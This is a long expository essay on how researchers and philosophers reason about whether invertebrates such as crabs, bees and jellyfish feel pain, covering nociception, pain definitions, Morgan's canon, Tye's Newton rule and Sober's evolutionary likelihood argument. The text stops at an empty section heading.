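# Other Minds and the Evidence for Sentience in Animals with Simple Nervous Systems

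## Sentience, pain and the range of simple nervous systems

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Almost nobody doubts that other people are sentient, and few doubt that dogs or cattle are. People disagree more about fish, and more still about crabs, bees, snails, worms and jellyfish, whose nervous systems are tiny, organized very differently from the human one, or both. Philosophers treat the question as a case of the problem of other minds, which is that a person can directly experience only their own mind and must infer that others exist.

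For much of the twentieth century, researchers on animal behaviour avoided the question of sentience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, interest returned after about 2000, as the study of human consciousness became more respected and lawmakers had to decide which animals welfare laws should cover. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* (Elwood, 2025) cites an estimate that people kill between 7.6 and 76 trillion shrimp and prawns a year. UK law now recognises decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, as sentient. Elwood, who ran many of the experiments on decapods, still acknowledges that nobody can know whether they feel pain.

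### Experience, and experience that feels good or bad

Phenomenal consciousness means having any subjective experience, whether or not it feels good or bad. The usual definition, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. This is different from being awake, and from noticing and responding to one's surroundings, which a great many animals plainly do. Self-awareness is a further step. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) stress in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that a sentient animal must have feelings but need not reflect on them or understand anyone else's.

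Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, point out that writers use "sentience" both for experience of any kind and, more narrowly, for experience with valence, a pleasant or unpleasant quality. Debates about animal welfare law generally concern sentience in the narrow sense, which the definition at the top also uses.

An animal might be phenomenally conscious without being sentient. It might see blue and smell salt without any of it feeling good or bad, and nothing anyone did to it would hurt. Nobody knows whether any real animal is like that. In humans, sensations and good or bad feelings occur together. Browning and Birch describe pain as a sensation of injury at some place in the body combined with a feeling of badness, which is what makes pain matter. Hunger, boredom, warmth and joy also feel good or bad, but most research on invertebrates so far concerns pain.

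The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes the question of which animals besides humans are conscious (the Distribution Question) from the question of what their experiences are like (the Phenomenological Question). Nagel took it for granted that bats, which find their way by echoes, have experiences, but argued that science could not discover what those experiences are like. One can therefore hold a firm answer to the first question while thinking the second can't be answered. Someone who thinks neither can be answered must also assume that consciousness explains nothing an animal does apart from talking. If feelings affect other behaviour, then that behaviour may provide some evidence of them.

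To call a crab sentient is to say that it has experiences and that some of them feel good or bad. The term therefore covers whether an animal has experiences and, to a small extent, what they are like. Apart from feeling bad, a crab's pain need not resemble the pain a person feels from a burn.

### From a hot plate to a felt burn

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli by the nervous system, and it can occur without any feeling. Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind associated with actual or potential injury. When someone burns a hand on a hot pan, both occur, but nociception begins before the person feels pain.

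When someone puts a hand on a hot plate, heat spreads into the skin and sets off nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. Their impulses travel towards the spinal cord along two kinds of nerve fibre. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) heated volunteers' skin with a laser while filming it with an infrared camera, and calculated speeds of 13 metres per second for the faster fibres (Aδ) and 0.8 for the slower ones (C).

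IU Pressbooks' *Reflexes* describes how the signal crosses two junctions between neurons in the spinal cord to reach the motor neuron that contracts the biceps. Meanwhile, another neuron in the cord inhibits the motor neuron of the triceps, which had been holding the arm out. The elbow bends and the hand comes off the plate. This reflex can happen without the brain, though the brain can strengthen or weaken it.

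The withdrawal reflex is fast. In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) gave electric shocks to the soles of 40 women's feet and recorded from a muscle in the shin. They looked for reflexes between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the shock, and the painful ones came at about 96 milliseconds on average. A hand is nearer to the spinal cord than a foot, so its reflex should be at least as quick.

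The same impulses also send a signal to the brain, which takes longer. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, fired brief laser pulses at the backs of 107 volunteers' hands and recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The first response specific to bodily sensation peaked at about 160 milliseconds, and a second, from the slow fibres, peaked at 710 to 730 milliseconds. People feel these as a prick followed by a burn. The delay roughly matches the fibres' speeds. Over about 0.7 metres of arm, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds at 15 metres per second and 700 milliseconds at 1 metre per second.

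These measurements suggest that the muscle is active before the cortex (the brain's outer layer) first responds, and that the hand has left the plate well before the burning feeling starts. This order of events is fairly secure, but the measurements can't establish exactly when the burn begins to hurt, because they come from different experiments and a wave in a scalp recording is not itself a feeling.

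Nociception and pain can also each occur without the other, so a withdrawn limb is, by itself, weak evidence of pain. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise, which UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives as an example of nociception without pain. Conversely, a patient whose stroke has damaged pathways in the brain can feel pain without any harmful stimulus. Anaesthetised laboratory animals still pull their limbs away from heat and pressure, according to the review *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*. Of the 445 reflexes that Thorell and colleagues recorded in fully awake women, 63 (about one in seven) followed shocks that the women rated below the level of just noticeable pain.

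### The official definitions

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definitions researchers and clinicians use worldwide, distinguishes nociception from pain. Its *Pain Terms* (2011) defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", where encoding means turning them into nerve signals. A noxious stimulus is one that damages normal tissue or threatens to. A nociceptor is a high-threshold sensory receptor, outside the brain and spinal cord, that can do this encoding. According to an accompanying note, encoding may lead to raised blood pressure or a withdrawal reflex, with no pain implied.

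Pain has had two official definitions, both beginning with "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". In the 1979 version, the experience was associated with actual or potential tissue damage, "or described in terms of such damage". Critics objected that newborns and animals cannot describe their pain. A task force of 14 spent about two years on a replacement. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives the new wording, "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage".

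Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, three philosophers whom the task force consulted in those two years, wrote that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how one can tell that someone is in pain. The new definition covers only the first. The accompanying notes address the second, and two of them bear directly on animals. One says that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, so finding nociceptors in a leech does not show that leeches feel pain. The other says that an inability to communicate does not rule pain out, which applies to leeches too.

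Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition both requires a connection between pain and tissue damage and permits cases without one. They are concerned with human patients who have no injury that a doctor can find. The word "resembling" raises a different problem for animals, because a crab cannot compare a new ache with the memory of a burn and report the likeness, as a person can.

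### Nets, ganglia and brains

The simplest kind of nervous system is the nerve net, a mesh of neurons spread through the body with no brain. Jellyfish have nerve nets. In *Clytia hemisphaerica*, a transparent jellyfish about a centimetre across, the nets cover the underside of the bell, the mouth and the tentacles, but most of the nervous system lies in two rings around the rim of the bell. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* (Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd, 2024) treats these rings as the animal's likely coordinating centre. The coordination is loose, since an 1882 experiment showed that tiny pieces cut from jellyfish of *Clytia*'s class keep swimming by themselves. Most pieces cut from jellyfish of the moon jellyfish's class do not, because their swimming rhythm comes from a few specialised spots.

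Leeches have a chain of ganglia, or clusters of neurons, along a nerve cord. There is roughly one ganglion for each body segment, with larger clusters at the head and tail. Each ganglion controls much of its own segment's movement. Clams and mussels also depend on separate ganglia, but theirs don't form a regular chain.

Insects and crustaceans have such a chain, with a small central brain at the front end. Parts of that brain, called integrative brain regions, combine information from several senses. In crabs and crayfish, researchers think that paired structures called hemiellipsoid bodies do this. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, also has a centralised nervous system, though a very small one.

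Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, the main cephalopods, have by far the largest invertebrate brains. An octopus brain has many distinct lobes, including the vertical lobe, a large region that integrates information. Most of the animal's neurons, however, are in its arms.

The counts below come mostly from Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*, a literature review by an advocacy organisation.

| Animal | Nervous system | Neurons | What the figure covers | Source |
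|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | Very small, centralised | 302 | Whole animal (hermaphrodite) | Animal Ethics |
| Jellyfish (*Clytia*) | Nerve nets and nerve rings | About 10,000 | Whole animal, 1 cm across | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Leech | Chain of ganglia | About 10,000 | Whole animal | Standard textbook figure |
| Fruit fly | Small central brain | About 100,000 | Brain | Animal Ethics |
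| Honeybee | Small central brain | About 1 million | Brain | Animal Ethics |
| Octopus | Large invertebrate brain | About 45 million cells | Central brain only | Animal Ethics |
| Human | Vertebrate brain | About 86 billion | Brain | Animal Ethics |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the rows do not all measure the same thing. The fruit fly figure is an old round number; the complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, has nearly 140,000 neurons. Estimates for a whole octopus, including its arms, reach about 500 million neurons. The jellyfish has about thirty times as many neurons as the nematode but a much less centralised nervous system, so a larger system is not always more centralised. Whether the number of neurons matters to sentience at all is a separate dispute.

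### Brains that evolved apart

Behaviour is older than neurons. Sponges have no neurons but can contract their bodies. Neurons evolved before the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals, split from the bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side. The modelling study *From single neurons to behavior in the jellyfish Aurelia aurita* notes that cnidarians and comb jellies are the only animals outside the bilaterians that have neurons. Central nervous systems evolved later, within the bilaterians.

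The bilaterians then divided into two branches. One led to the vertebrates (fish, birds, mammals and their relatives). The other split again, with arthropods (insects, crustaceans, spiders) and nematodes on one side, and molluscs and segmented worms such as leeches on the other. Fossils of arthropods, molluscs and early relatives of the vertebrates appear in rocks more than 500 million years old, so the three lines had separated by then. An octopus is therefore more closely related to a clam or a leech than to any fish, and it is as distantly related to humans as a fly is.

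Biologists call a trait homologous when two species inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent when it evolved separately in each. Neurons are probably homologous across all these animals. Their last common ancestor may also have had a simple concentration of nerve cells, but nothing like the brain of a bee, an octopus or a mouse. Those three brains evolved most of their complexity separately. Cunningham and colleagues caution that when they work in similar ways, it is often uncertain whether the similarity is due to inheritance or convergence.

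It is hard to tell whether a crab or a bee feels anything, because neither can say so, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, a leading sceptic about claims of animal feeling, calls verbal report the gold standard of evidence about consciousness. Behaviour can be studied, but the hot plate example shows that a well-aimed protective movement can start before any feeling. A paramecium, a single cell with no nervous system, backs away from strong salt or acid, and hardly anyone thinks it feels pain. But explaining why lacking a nervous system should count against pain, when lacking a human-style cortex perhaps should not, would require a mature theory of consciousness, and Browning and Birch concede that there is none. Supporters of global workspace theory, which links consciousness to the sharing of information across the brain, look for functional signs such as attention and working memory.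 Supporters of integrated information theory look at a system's physical structure and doubt that such signs are relevant. Researchers therefore rely on markers, observable traits that raise the probability of sentience without proving it, such as those in the eight criteria from Birch and colleagues. They still have to argue why each marker should raise the probability at all.

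## Reasoning from one's own mind to an animal's

People can observe only their own feelings, so an argument that a marker in a crab or a bee indicates feeling has to start from a human case and extend it. Philosophers developed the main ways of doing this for the minds of other people, and each is weaker when applied to a bee.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in 1865. He wrote that people know a chain of three links in their own case: something happens to the body, such as a pin entering a finger; the person feels something; and the feeling leads to outward behaviour, such as a cry. In others they can observe only the first and last links, but these follow each other just as regularly. Mill concluded that something must connect them in others too, and that the reasonable choice is a feeling, since a feeling connects them in oneself. He compared this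 with Newton's argument that the force holding the planets in their orbits is the force that makes an apple fall. Newton had to show only that nobody needed to suppose another force, not that no other force could hold the planets in orbit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a passage in which Mill gives two kinds of evidence that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his own, and they behave in ways that feelings cause in his own case. A bee shows some of the same behaviour, but its body is much less like a human's.

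Many philosophers came to think the argument too weak even for people, because it generalises from a single case. Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* quotes a version of this objection from John Dupré, in which someone whose first hard rectangular object was a radio would be wrong to conclude that all such objects make noises. Someone who knows only one mind seems to be in the same position when generalising about billions of people. A. J. Ayer replied that a person observes the link between feeling and behaviour countless times, in all sorts of circumstances. But all those observations still come from the same person.

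Benham thinks the critics have mistaken an analogy for a generalisation. A generalisation about swans gets stronger as we observe more swans. An analogy infers that two things which share several properties also share another, so its strength depends on how similar they are. A chemist can experiment on a single lump of gold and draw conclusions about gold in general, because lumps of gold hardly vary.

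This reply seems right, but it depends on which similarities are relevant. As Benham points out, a person and a table both have three dimensions and may be equally far from San Diego. Nobody thinks these similarities bear on whether the table has feelings, but it is hard to say why without assuming something about what feelings depend on. This difficulty hardly matters when we compare two people, because they are alike in almost every respect that anyone could think relevant. It is much more serious when we compare a person with a bee, which has neurons and can learn but has a tiny brain that is arranged differently. Benham therefore recommends caution about attributing experiences to other animals, but does not deny that they may have them.

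Critics also object that nobody can check the conclusion. Ayer observed that even telepathy would not help, because a feeling that reached me by telepathy would be my feeling and not yours. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered that if nobody can verify the conclusion, nobody can refute it either. Norman Malcolm made a more radical criticism which, if correct, defeats the argument at its first premise. He followed Wittgenstein in denying that people learn what pain is from their own case.

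Hyslop bases his defence of analogy on the principle that like causes have like effects. Physical states of my body seem to cause my feelings, so similar physical states in other people should cause similar feelings in them. He rejects the reverse principle, that like effects have like causes, because another person's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. His argument works well for other people, whose brains are like mine, but it gives much less support for feelings in a bee, however much the bee's behaviour resembles a human's.

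### Inference to the best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that belief in other minds can rest on inference to the best explanation, the same kind of reasoning that supports belief in electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe better than any rival hypothesis does, whether or not electrons resemble anything familiar. Pargetter considered three rival accounts of other people's behaviour and found them all implausible: that God moves other people like puppets, that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's mental states are entirely unlike mine. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that anyone will find a better solution to the problem of other minds.

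The inference is strong for humans in large part because of language. People describe their experiences in detail and discuss small differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal consciousness notes that what they say mostly fits their facial expressions and other behaviour. Someone who says that a tooth hurts more with cold water, for example, will usually wince at cold water. If other people had no experiences, it would be very hard to explain why they all talked about them at length and consistently.

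A bee cannot tell us what it feels. Researchers have tried to teach human-like languages mainly to great apes, with some related work on parrots and dolphins, but no animal has learned to converse well enough to settle whether it is sentient. For bees, the remaining evidence is their movements, learning and physiology. Nociception without feeling is a serious rival explanation for this evidence because, unlike divine puppetry, it actually happens, for example in anaesthetised patients. The hypothesis that a bee feels pain therefore has to explain something that unfelt nociception would not.

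Pargetter saw an advantage in inference to the best explanation because it can apply to creatures whose behaviour is unlike ours. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour, broadly described, does not favour feelings over other internal causes unless one also draws on one's own case. Benham agrees, and adds that knowing feelings from the inside gives the hypothesis of feelings a higher prior probability than its rivals. If so, inference to the best explanation depends on the argument from analogy and shares its weakness when applied to bees. Benham also remarks that the argument from analogy accounts for the way people hesitate over whether animals and robots have feelings, while inference to the best explanation does not. But this hesitation is a fact about people and may be a prejudice.

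The method also requires feelings to have effects, because feelings without effects could not explain behaviour. T. H. Huxley denied in 1874 that they have any. He had found that frogs went on making much the same movements after he cut the spinal cord or removed large parts of the brain, and he concluded that behaviour does not need consciousness. William James replied in 1890 that pain and pleasure match an animal's needs too well for feelings to have no effects. If they had none, burning might just as easily feel delightful and breathing agonising. James's argument is a good reason to think that feelings affect behaviour in the animals that have them, but it does not show which animals those are.

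### Lloyd Morgan's clocks

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan imagined a chronometer, a highly accurate timepiece, that has a mind and takes other timepieces apart to find out what their minds are like. Some are chronometers with works apparently just like its own, and it infers that their minds are similar too. Others have cruder works on the same plan, and it infers simpler minds of the same general sort. Then it opens a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum rather than a spring and a balance wheel like the chronometer's. The chronometer declines to say whether the kitchen clock's mind is much like its own or quite different.

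In Morgan's analogy, the chronometers stand for other people, the cruder timepieces for other vertebrates, and the kitchen clock for insects, crustaceans and molluscs. He wrote that anyone who studies ants and bees carefully will be convinced that they profit from experience and control their actions, but he confined the book to the higher vertebrates.

Morgan also considered the opposing argument that the demands of living in the same world may have given all animals similar minds. He granted that this has some force, but pointed out that insects live in the same world as us and have very different bodies. He saw no reason to expect their minds to be more like ours than their bodies are.

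Morgan called his method doubly inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two inductions as a step from oneself to other people and a step from people to other animals. Morgan's chapter has a slightly different emphasis. Psychologists learn how their own minds work by introspection and how other beings behave by observation, then use what they know of their own minds to interpret that behaviour. They do this for both people and animals, but people can help by talking. Morgan compared language to an extra pair of hands on a chronometer, which it could set at will to show another chronometer what its mechanism had been doing earlier. He thought the method became less reliable as minds differed more, even between people, and gave children as an example.

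### Morgan's canon

If people can understand animals only through their own minds, they are likely to overestimate how much animals' minds resemble theirs. Morgan's remedy, now known as Morgan's canon, was that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the case of his dog, which learned to open a gate after happening to lift the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might think the dog understood latches, but trial and error is enough to explain it. Morgan later added that the canon allows explanations by a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

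Many people mistake Morgan's canon for a preference for simple explanations. Morgan admitted that it often seems simpler to suppose that an animal reasons as we do, but answered that simplicity does not make an explanation true. Long ages of erosion formed the Colorado's canyon, although a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation.

Morgan himself defended the canon on evolutionary grounds. He thought evolution had probably raised some faculties and lowered others in each species, according to its way of life, so a dog might surpass people in some lower faculty and fall short in the others. He considered it less likely that an animal's mind was a human mind without the highest faculties, or a human mind reduced in every respect. Since higher faculties evolved from lower ones, he reasoned, some animals must be at a stage where the higher ones have not yet appeared, so we should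 not assume an animal has them without good reason.

Philosophers have generally thought that this argument fails. Sober (2000) agreed in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend the argument in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They reconstruct it from Morgan's assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions hold, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces is not evidence that the higher one has evolved. The strength of the argument depends on these assumptions, which Clatterbuck and Sober do not set out to defend.

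In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick lists a series of published critiques of the canon and acknowledges that it remains influential despite them. One difficulty is that "simpler" can mean different things. An explanation with fewer mental processes may require more evolutionary changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who did not appear to use the canon to separate associative learning from more sophisticated cognition, although it is often used that way in the published literature.

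It is also unclear whether the canon applies to sentience at all. Morgan's examples concern reasoning, and pain is not obviously a higher faculty than learning by trial and error. Margaret Floy Washburn, whose textbook *The Animal Mind* appeared in 1908, accepted the canon and took it to favour simple conscious states over complex ones. She was willing to speculate about what an amoeba experiences. Anyone who thinks that consciousness is sophisticated and evolved late will instead use the canon to deny it to insects. The canon cannot settle this disagreement, because each side has already assumed how high a faculty feeling is.

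### Newton's rule

Michael Tye, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, starts from the opposite presumption. He argues in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* that we can attribute experience to animals using only a principle about evidence, without a theory of what experience is. The principle, which comes from Newton, is to assign the same causes to effects of the same kind as far as possible. If a behaviour has a conscious cause in humans and an animal behaves the same way, it is rational to prefer the hypothesis that the animal's behaviour also has a conscious cause, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Tye concludes that hermit crabs can feel pain and that honeybees can feel something like anxiety.

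In a review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, Klein explains that Tye's rule makes it rational to prefer one hypothesis to its denial, which may fall short of a reason to believe it. Klein regards the canon and the rule as mirror images. Under the canon, one denies consciousness unless there is a good reason to attribute it, and under the rule, one attributes it unless there is a good reason not to. The choice between them depends partly on which mistake would be worse, which is a separate question.

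Applying the rule requires deciding when two behaviours are of the same kind. Klein gives the example of an insect that tears off its own leg to escape a trap. A person who did that would be overcoming terrible pain. But Klein notes that an insect's outer covering does not regrow, so an insect gains less by protecting a badly damaged leg. Tearing off a leg may therefore be quite a different kind of act for an insect than for a person.

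Anyone reasoning this way must also decide what counts as a reason to think otherwise. The obvious candidate is a very different nervous system, but Tye denies that neural differences in themselves undercut a psychological explanation. Many philosophers would agree with him at least that one mental state can have different physical bases, just as clocks of different construction can tell the same time. Morgan's chronometer could accept this too, since it concluded only that it could not tell whether the kitchen clock had a mind.

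Klein is unsure whether Tye thinks a contrary reason shows that the animal probably feels nothing or just removes the reason for thinking that it feels something. A different nervous system plausibly only removes the reason. Newton's rule supports assuming the same cause when nothing more is known, but biologists know that the neural causes of behaviour differ a great deal between a bee and a person. The psychological causes might still be the same, but the neural differences make a general presumption of sameness much weaker. Sober's analysis can be used to work out how much weaker.

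### Counting evolutionary changes

Sober imagines two individuals, Self and Other, who both show some behaviour B. Self has a mental state M, such as pain, which produces B. A different internal mechanism, A, could produce B without M. Sober asks whether Self's having M is evidence that Other has M rather than A. He wants to know whether Self's case adds anything to the evidence from Other's behaviour, which might already be good evidence that Other has M.

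According to Sober, the fact that one's own behaviour comes from a mental state is not, taken alone, evidence that similar behaviour in an animal does too. He draws on a dispute between the philosopher Carl Hempel and the statistician I. J. Good. Hempel thought that seeing a black raven must, as a matter of logic, support the claim that all ravens are black. Good replied that this depends on what else one knows. Suppose that the world contains either a few ravens, all black, or a great many ravens, nearly all black. One is more likely to come across a black raven if there are many, so seeing one is evidence for the world in which the claim is false. An observation supports a hypothesis only given other assumptions, and Sober proposes shared ancestry as the assumption for reasoning from oneself to another animal.

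Biologists who reconstruct family trees often prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. For example, sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles do not. If the common ancestor of all three was wingless, grouping sparrows with robins requires only one change, the evolution of wings, while grouping robins with crocodiles requires at least two.

The same count applies to minds. Suppose that the early ancestors of Self and Other did not show B and had neither M nor A. If Self and Other both have M, one change is enough, because M could have evolved before their lineages separated and passed to both. If Self has M and Other has A, at least two changes are needed, so the hypothesis that they share M is more parsimonious. The primatologist Frans de Waal used this argument to support the view that closely related species that behave alike probably do so for the same mental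 reasons.

The result depends on whether the early ancestors already had A. Sober mentions in a note that if they did, the two hypotheses are equally parsimonious. Each requires only one change from A to M, which happens before the lineages separate if both have M and afterwards if only Self does. This exception matters for pain, where A is nociception without feeling. Even single-celled organisms back away from acid, so the oldest mechanisms for avoiding harm may well have been unfelt. If they were, counting changes gives no reason to attribute pain to an animal just because it avoids harm.

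### From counting to probability

Sober does not value parsimony for its own sake. He thinks it matters here only because it reflects likelihood, which in statistics means the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation. The observation is that Self has M, and the competing hypotheses are that Other has M and that Other has A. Sober argues that

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A),

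where the vertical bar means "given that". The inequality follows from three assumptions. Heritability means that a descendant is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor had A. It does not require that descendants usually resemble their ancestors. Chance means that all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that nothing is certain or impossible. The third assumption is that lineages evolve independently once they have separated, so that a change in one does not make a change in the other more or less likely.

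The reasoning goes back to Hans Reichenbach's work on common causes, and a short calculation brings out what each assumption contributes. Let p be the probability that the last common ancestor had M, and 1 − p the probability that it had A. Let s₁ be the probability that Self has M if the ancestor had M, and s₀ the probability if the ancestor had A. Let o₁ and o₀ be the same probabilities for Other. Because the lineages are independent, the probability that both have M is ps₁o₁ + (1 − p)s₀o₀. Subtracting the probability that they would both have M by coincidence, which is Pr(Self has M) × Pr(Other has M), leaves

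p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)(o₁ − o₀).

Heritability makes both differences positive, and chance keeps p strictly between 0 and 1. The result is therefore greater than zero, so Self and Other share M more often than they would by coincidence, and the inequality holds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the common ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, that both lineages kept behaviour B, and that each lineage switched mechanisms with probability e. If Other has M, then either the ancestor had M (probability 1 − e) and Self's lineage kept it (probability 1 − e), or the ancestor had A (probability e) and Self's lineage switched to M (probability e). The probability that Self has M is therefore (1 − e)² + e². If Other has A, Self has M only if exactly one of the two lineages switched, which has probability 2e(1 − e).

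| Probability of a switch in each lineage (e) | Self has M, given that Other has M | Self has M, given that Other has A | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The inequality holds whenever e is below one half, but at 0.4 the evidence is very weak, because Self is only about 1.1 times as likely to have M if Other has M as it is if Other has A. At 0.5 the ancestor's mechanism makes no difference to its descendants' mechanisms, so heritability fails and Self's having M is no evidence that Other has it.

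Close relatives are better guides because longer separation generally allows more switching. Sober shows that this follows if evolutionary changes are equally probable in different branches over the same period. But a close relative whose lineage has changed unusually fast could be a worse guide than a distant one whose lineage has hardly changed.

This analysis also gives a better answer to the objection about generalising from one case. Sober compares two minds to two urns of coloured balls. We can learn about one urn from a single ball drawn from the other if something connects their contents, but without a connection we learn nothing even from a thousand balls. So a sceptic who says that my own case is no guide to anyone else's is making the factual claim that nothing connects the two, which may be false for relatives.

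Unlike inference to the best explanation, Sober's argument does not require M to cause anything. If pain were a by-product, with no effects of its own, of the brain state that produces the behaviour, relatives could still inherit both the brain state and the pain.

### How much evidence, and from what starting point

One of the two quantities Sober leaves open is the strength of the evidence, which in the example depends on e. Nobody has measured e for pain, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Biologists find out whether a trait is heritable by observing which relatives have it, but nobody can observe which animals have pain. The heritability of the behaviour cannot be used instead because, as Sober acknowledges, behaviour can be heritable when M is not, and vice versa. He answers that nobody has to begin in complete ignorance of other minds, and that tentative opinions about some individuals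 are enough to support tentative opinions about heritability. That is reasonable for people and perhaps for mammals, but for invertebrates those opinions about individuals are themselves in dispute.

The other quantity is the prior, the probability that Other has M before one takes Self into account. The inequality guarantees that learning about Self raises this probability, but not that the result is high. In the example with e at 0.1, the probability that Other has M rises from 0.50 to 0.82. If the common ancestor instead had only a 0.1 probability of having M, the probability for Other would rise from 0.18 to 0.50. Two people could therefore accept Sober's whole argument, and even agree about e, but disagree about whether Other probably feels pain.

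### A person and a bee

Sober identifies two conditions that remove the support altogether. One is that the behaviour is convergent. If the relatives on the branches between Self and Other lack B, the best reconstruction may be that B evolved twice. Some mechanism for B must then also have evolved twice, and supposing that it was M in one lineage and A in the other requires no extra changes. Sober's example is ants that capture and exploit other ants, which biologists have called slave-making. This behaviour and human slavery were not inherited from a common ancestor, so parsimony gives no reason to look for similar motives.

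Some simple behaviour that people and bees share, such as withdrawing from a harmful stimulus, may be homologous. But pain does not start the withdrawal reflex in people, so the same reflex in bees is not grounds for inferring by analogy that they feel pain. Pain is more plausibly involved when a person puts up with an injury for the sake of a reward or learns to avoid a place. If the bee's versions of these abilities depend on brain complexity that evolved separately, they are probably convergent. The behaviour most likely to be homologous therefore tends to be the least closely tied to feeling. This conclusion is tentative, because the origin of such similarities is often uncertain.

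The other condition is that we know Self and Other produce the behaviour with different neural machinery. Suppose their ancestor had physical state P0, a person now produces B by means of P1, and a bee does so by means of P2. Getting from P0 to both P1 and P2 takes at least two changes. The hypotheses that the bee does and does not feel pain are tied, because any mental difference comes with the physical one and requires no further change.

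The weak point here is the word "different". Any two brains differ in some way, even those of identical twins, so only relevant differences can count, as Sober says. People and bees are much more alike in their single neurons than in their whole brains, and which level matters for pain depends on what pain requires. This is the relevance problem that Benham found in the argument from analogy. Someone who thinks that pain depends on properties common to all neurons could reject the tie, but it is hard to avoid if pain depends on how a brain is organised.

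On the more natural reading, both conditions apply to the bee, at least for its more sophisticated behaviour. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so human pain adds nothing to the case for bee pain, but it isn't evidence that bees feel nothing either. This result supports Morgan's refusal to give an opinion more than it supports denying that insects feel or Tye's preference for the view that they do. The bee's behaviour may still provide evidence about its feelings without any comparison with people. Sober thinks we would have to rely on that approach for beings from another planet too.

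Sober points out, however, that any common cause could connect two minds, not only shared ancestry. Two unrelated people in the same town may both have influenza because it is going around. Similarly, if harm posed the same problem for the ancestors of bees and of people, and feeling was by far the best solution, natural selection might have produced feeling twice. Morgan thought this argument about a shared world established little. Strengthening it would require knowing what feeling is for, and researchers have proposed many functions for consciousness without agreeing on any.

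Sober's discussion of chimpanzees suggests a more practical approach. Researchers wanted to know whether chimpanzees think about what others think, as well as having ordinary beliefs and desires. People do both, so behaviour that ordinary beliefs and desires can produce is no evidence that chimpanzees also think about other minds. The researchers needed to find behaviour that would occur only if a chimpanzee thought about other minds, or would at least be much more likely if it did. Pain raises a similar problem. People have nociception and pain together, but an animal that merely reacts to harm may have only nociception. Researchers therefore need to look for responses that would be improbable without feeling. The best way to identify these responses is to study people, who can report whether they felt anything.

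## Which responses need feeling and which occur without it

Researchers test whether a response depends on experience by comparing what people do when they are aware of a stimulus with what they do when it reaches the brain unnoticed. A response that people perform well only when they are aware of the stimulus is a candidate marker of experience in a crab or a bee, while one they perform equally well either way is poor evidence. It is difficult to present a stimulus that reaches the brain without the person noticing it.

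### Sight without seeing

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when asked to guess, they do better than chance at telling which way something there is moving, or which of two objects is larger. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, bring together many such results. Patients can avoid obstacles they say they cannot see, and open their fingers to the right width to grasp an object, but they lose both abilities if made to wait two seconds before moving. People who have lost conscious touch similarly respond correctly to a touch only while it lasts. Unconscious perception can therefore guide an immediate movement, but it seems not to leave a memory that the person can use a moment later.

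In healthy people, researchers use masking, in which they briefly flash a picture and follow it with a jumbled pattern, often with another pattern before it. With the right timing, the viewer reports seeing only the patterns. Masking lets researchers compare the same person's responses to seen and unseen pictures, but it relies on that person's reports, and someone who caught a faint glimpse may say they were guessing.

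### The facilitation hypothesis

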